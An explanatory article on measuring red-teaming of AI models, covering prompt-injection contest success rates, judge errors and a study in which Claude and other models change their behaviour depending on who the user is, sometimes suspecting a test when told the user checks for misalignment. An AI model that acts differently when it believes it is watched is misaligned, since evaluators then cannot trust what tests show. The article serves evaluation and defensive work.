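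Repeated contests could directly check predictions of how many new families of successful attacks will be found. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection AI, Gray Swan held six rounds of its prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. If Gray Swan sorted all the successful attacks by one rule, it could compare the number of new families in each round with the number predicted from earlier rounds. Changes to the models and scenarios would complicate the comparison, but they would also show how quickly an estimate goes out of date.

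### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize researchers for comparing a red-teaming attack allowed 392 tries with one allowed a single try. They liken this to judging two medical treatments by comparing two-year survival on one with three-year survival on the other. They ask researchers to specify three things before testing: what counts as success, which harmful goals the prompts represent, and what the attacker can know and do.

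Success rates in Gray Swan's contests depend heavily on the denominator. In the prompt-injection contest, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that people submitted for judging. Comparing that 3.2% with the agent challenge's 12.7% per user session would make attacks seem to have become about a quarter as successful, although the two contests' rates per attempt are almost the same.

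Errors by the judge affect the rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failed attacks wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two equally vulnerable models and still report an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. For example, it might recognize 90% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly count 30% of the failed ones as successes, but recognize 76% and wrongly count 16% on the second.

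False alarms matter more as models become harder to break. For example, suppose that 0.5% of attacks work, and that a judge catches 90% of these but also counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate would be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and roughly two thirds of the reported successes would be false.

Judges also disagree because they apply different definitions. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, a model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the eight judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Some disagreements were mistakes. One filter counted dozens of replies that the human annotator had not, most of them refusals that the filter apparently flagged for mentioning bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depended on the pass mark. On one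 judge's five-point scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

Yet all eight judges found the same one of the experiment's two attack methods more successful, by at least 58 percentage points. A flawed judge can still detect a gap that large, but a gap of one or two points between rival models may come entirely from the judging. Both papers recommend checking the judge against human decisions, and Chouldechova and colleagues want its errors reported separately for each model.

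### When the model recognises its tester

A model may also respond differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published a study of this effect, *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The researchers presented Claude with 280 users in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. They kept the tasks the same and varied the user's name, email address and occupation.

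Claude was slightly more cautious with the well-known AI figures than with the public. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It also gave slightly lower marks when grading other answers. With invented employees of the same organisations, the differences were in the same direction but smaller.

Average refusal rates barely changed, but responses to borderline requests varied between individuals. Claude was less suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads its character training at Anthropic, and gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often than average. It gave the linguist Emily Bender such help 13 points less often than average. The researchers stress that these results describe how the models behave and are not evidence about the people named.

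The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never did, but their behaviour still changed, so a developer could not rely on that reasoning to detect the effect.

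In a part of the study especially relevant to internal teams, the researchers told Claude that an otherwise unknown user tested Anthropic's assistants for misaligned behaviour. Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points, a larger drop than for the average famous AI figure. For some of these users, nearly half the time, Claude considered in its response that the exchange might be a test.

Staff can easily reveal this information by accident, because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gives the model the user's account email address. Internal testers should therefore use accounts and folders that don't reveal their employer or job, and repeat some attacks under several identities to see whether the results change. Prominent outside researchers and auditors need the same precautions.

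The study does not show that staff find fewer failures than outsiders. Its tasks involved no sustained attacks, and the responses to Askell and Bender suggest that a recognised tester could get more help or less. Early trials of more objective tasks, such as judging whether a model had cheated, showed no detectable effect.

Hiding the tester's identity may not be enough if the model can still detect the test. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that auditors should find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, objected that reviewing random samples of ordinary use "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".
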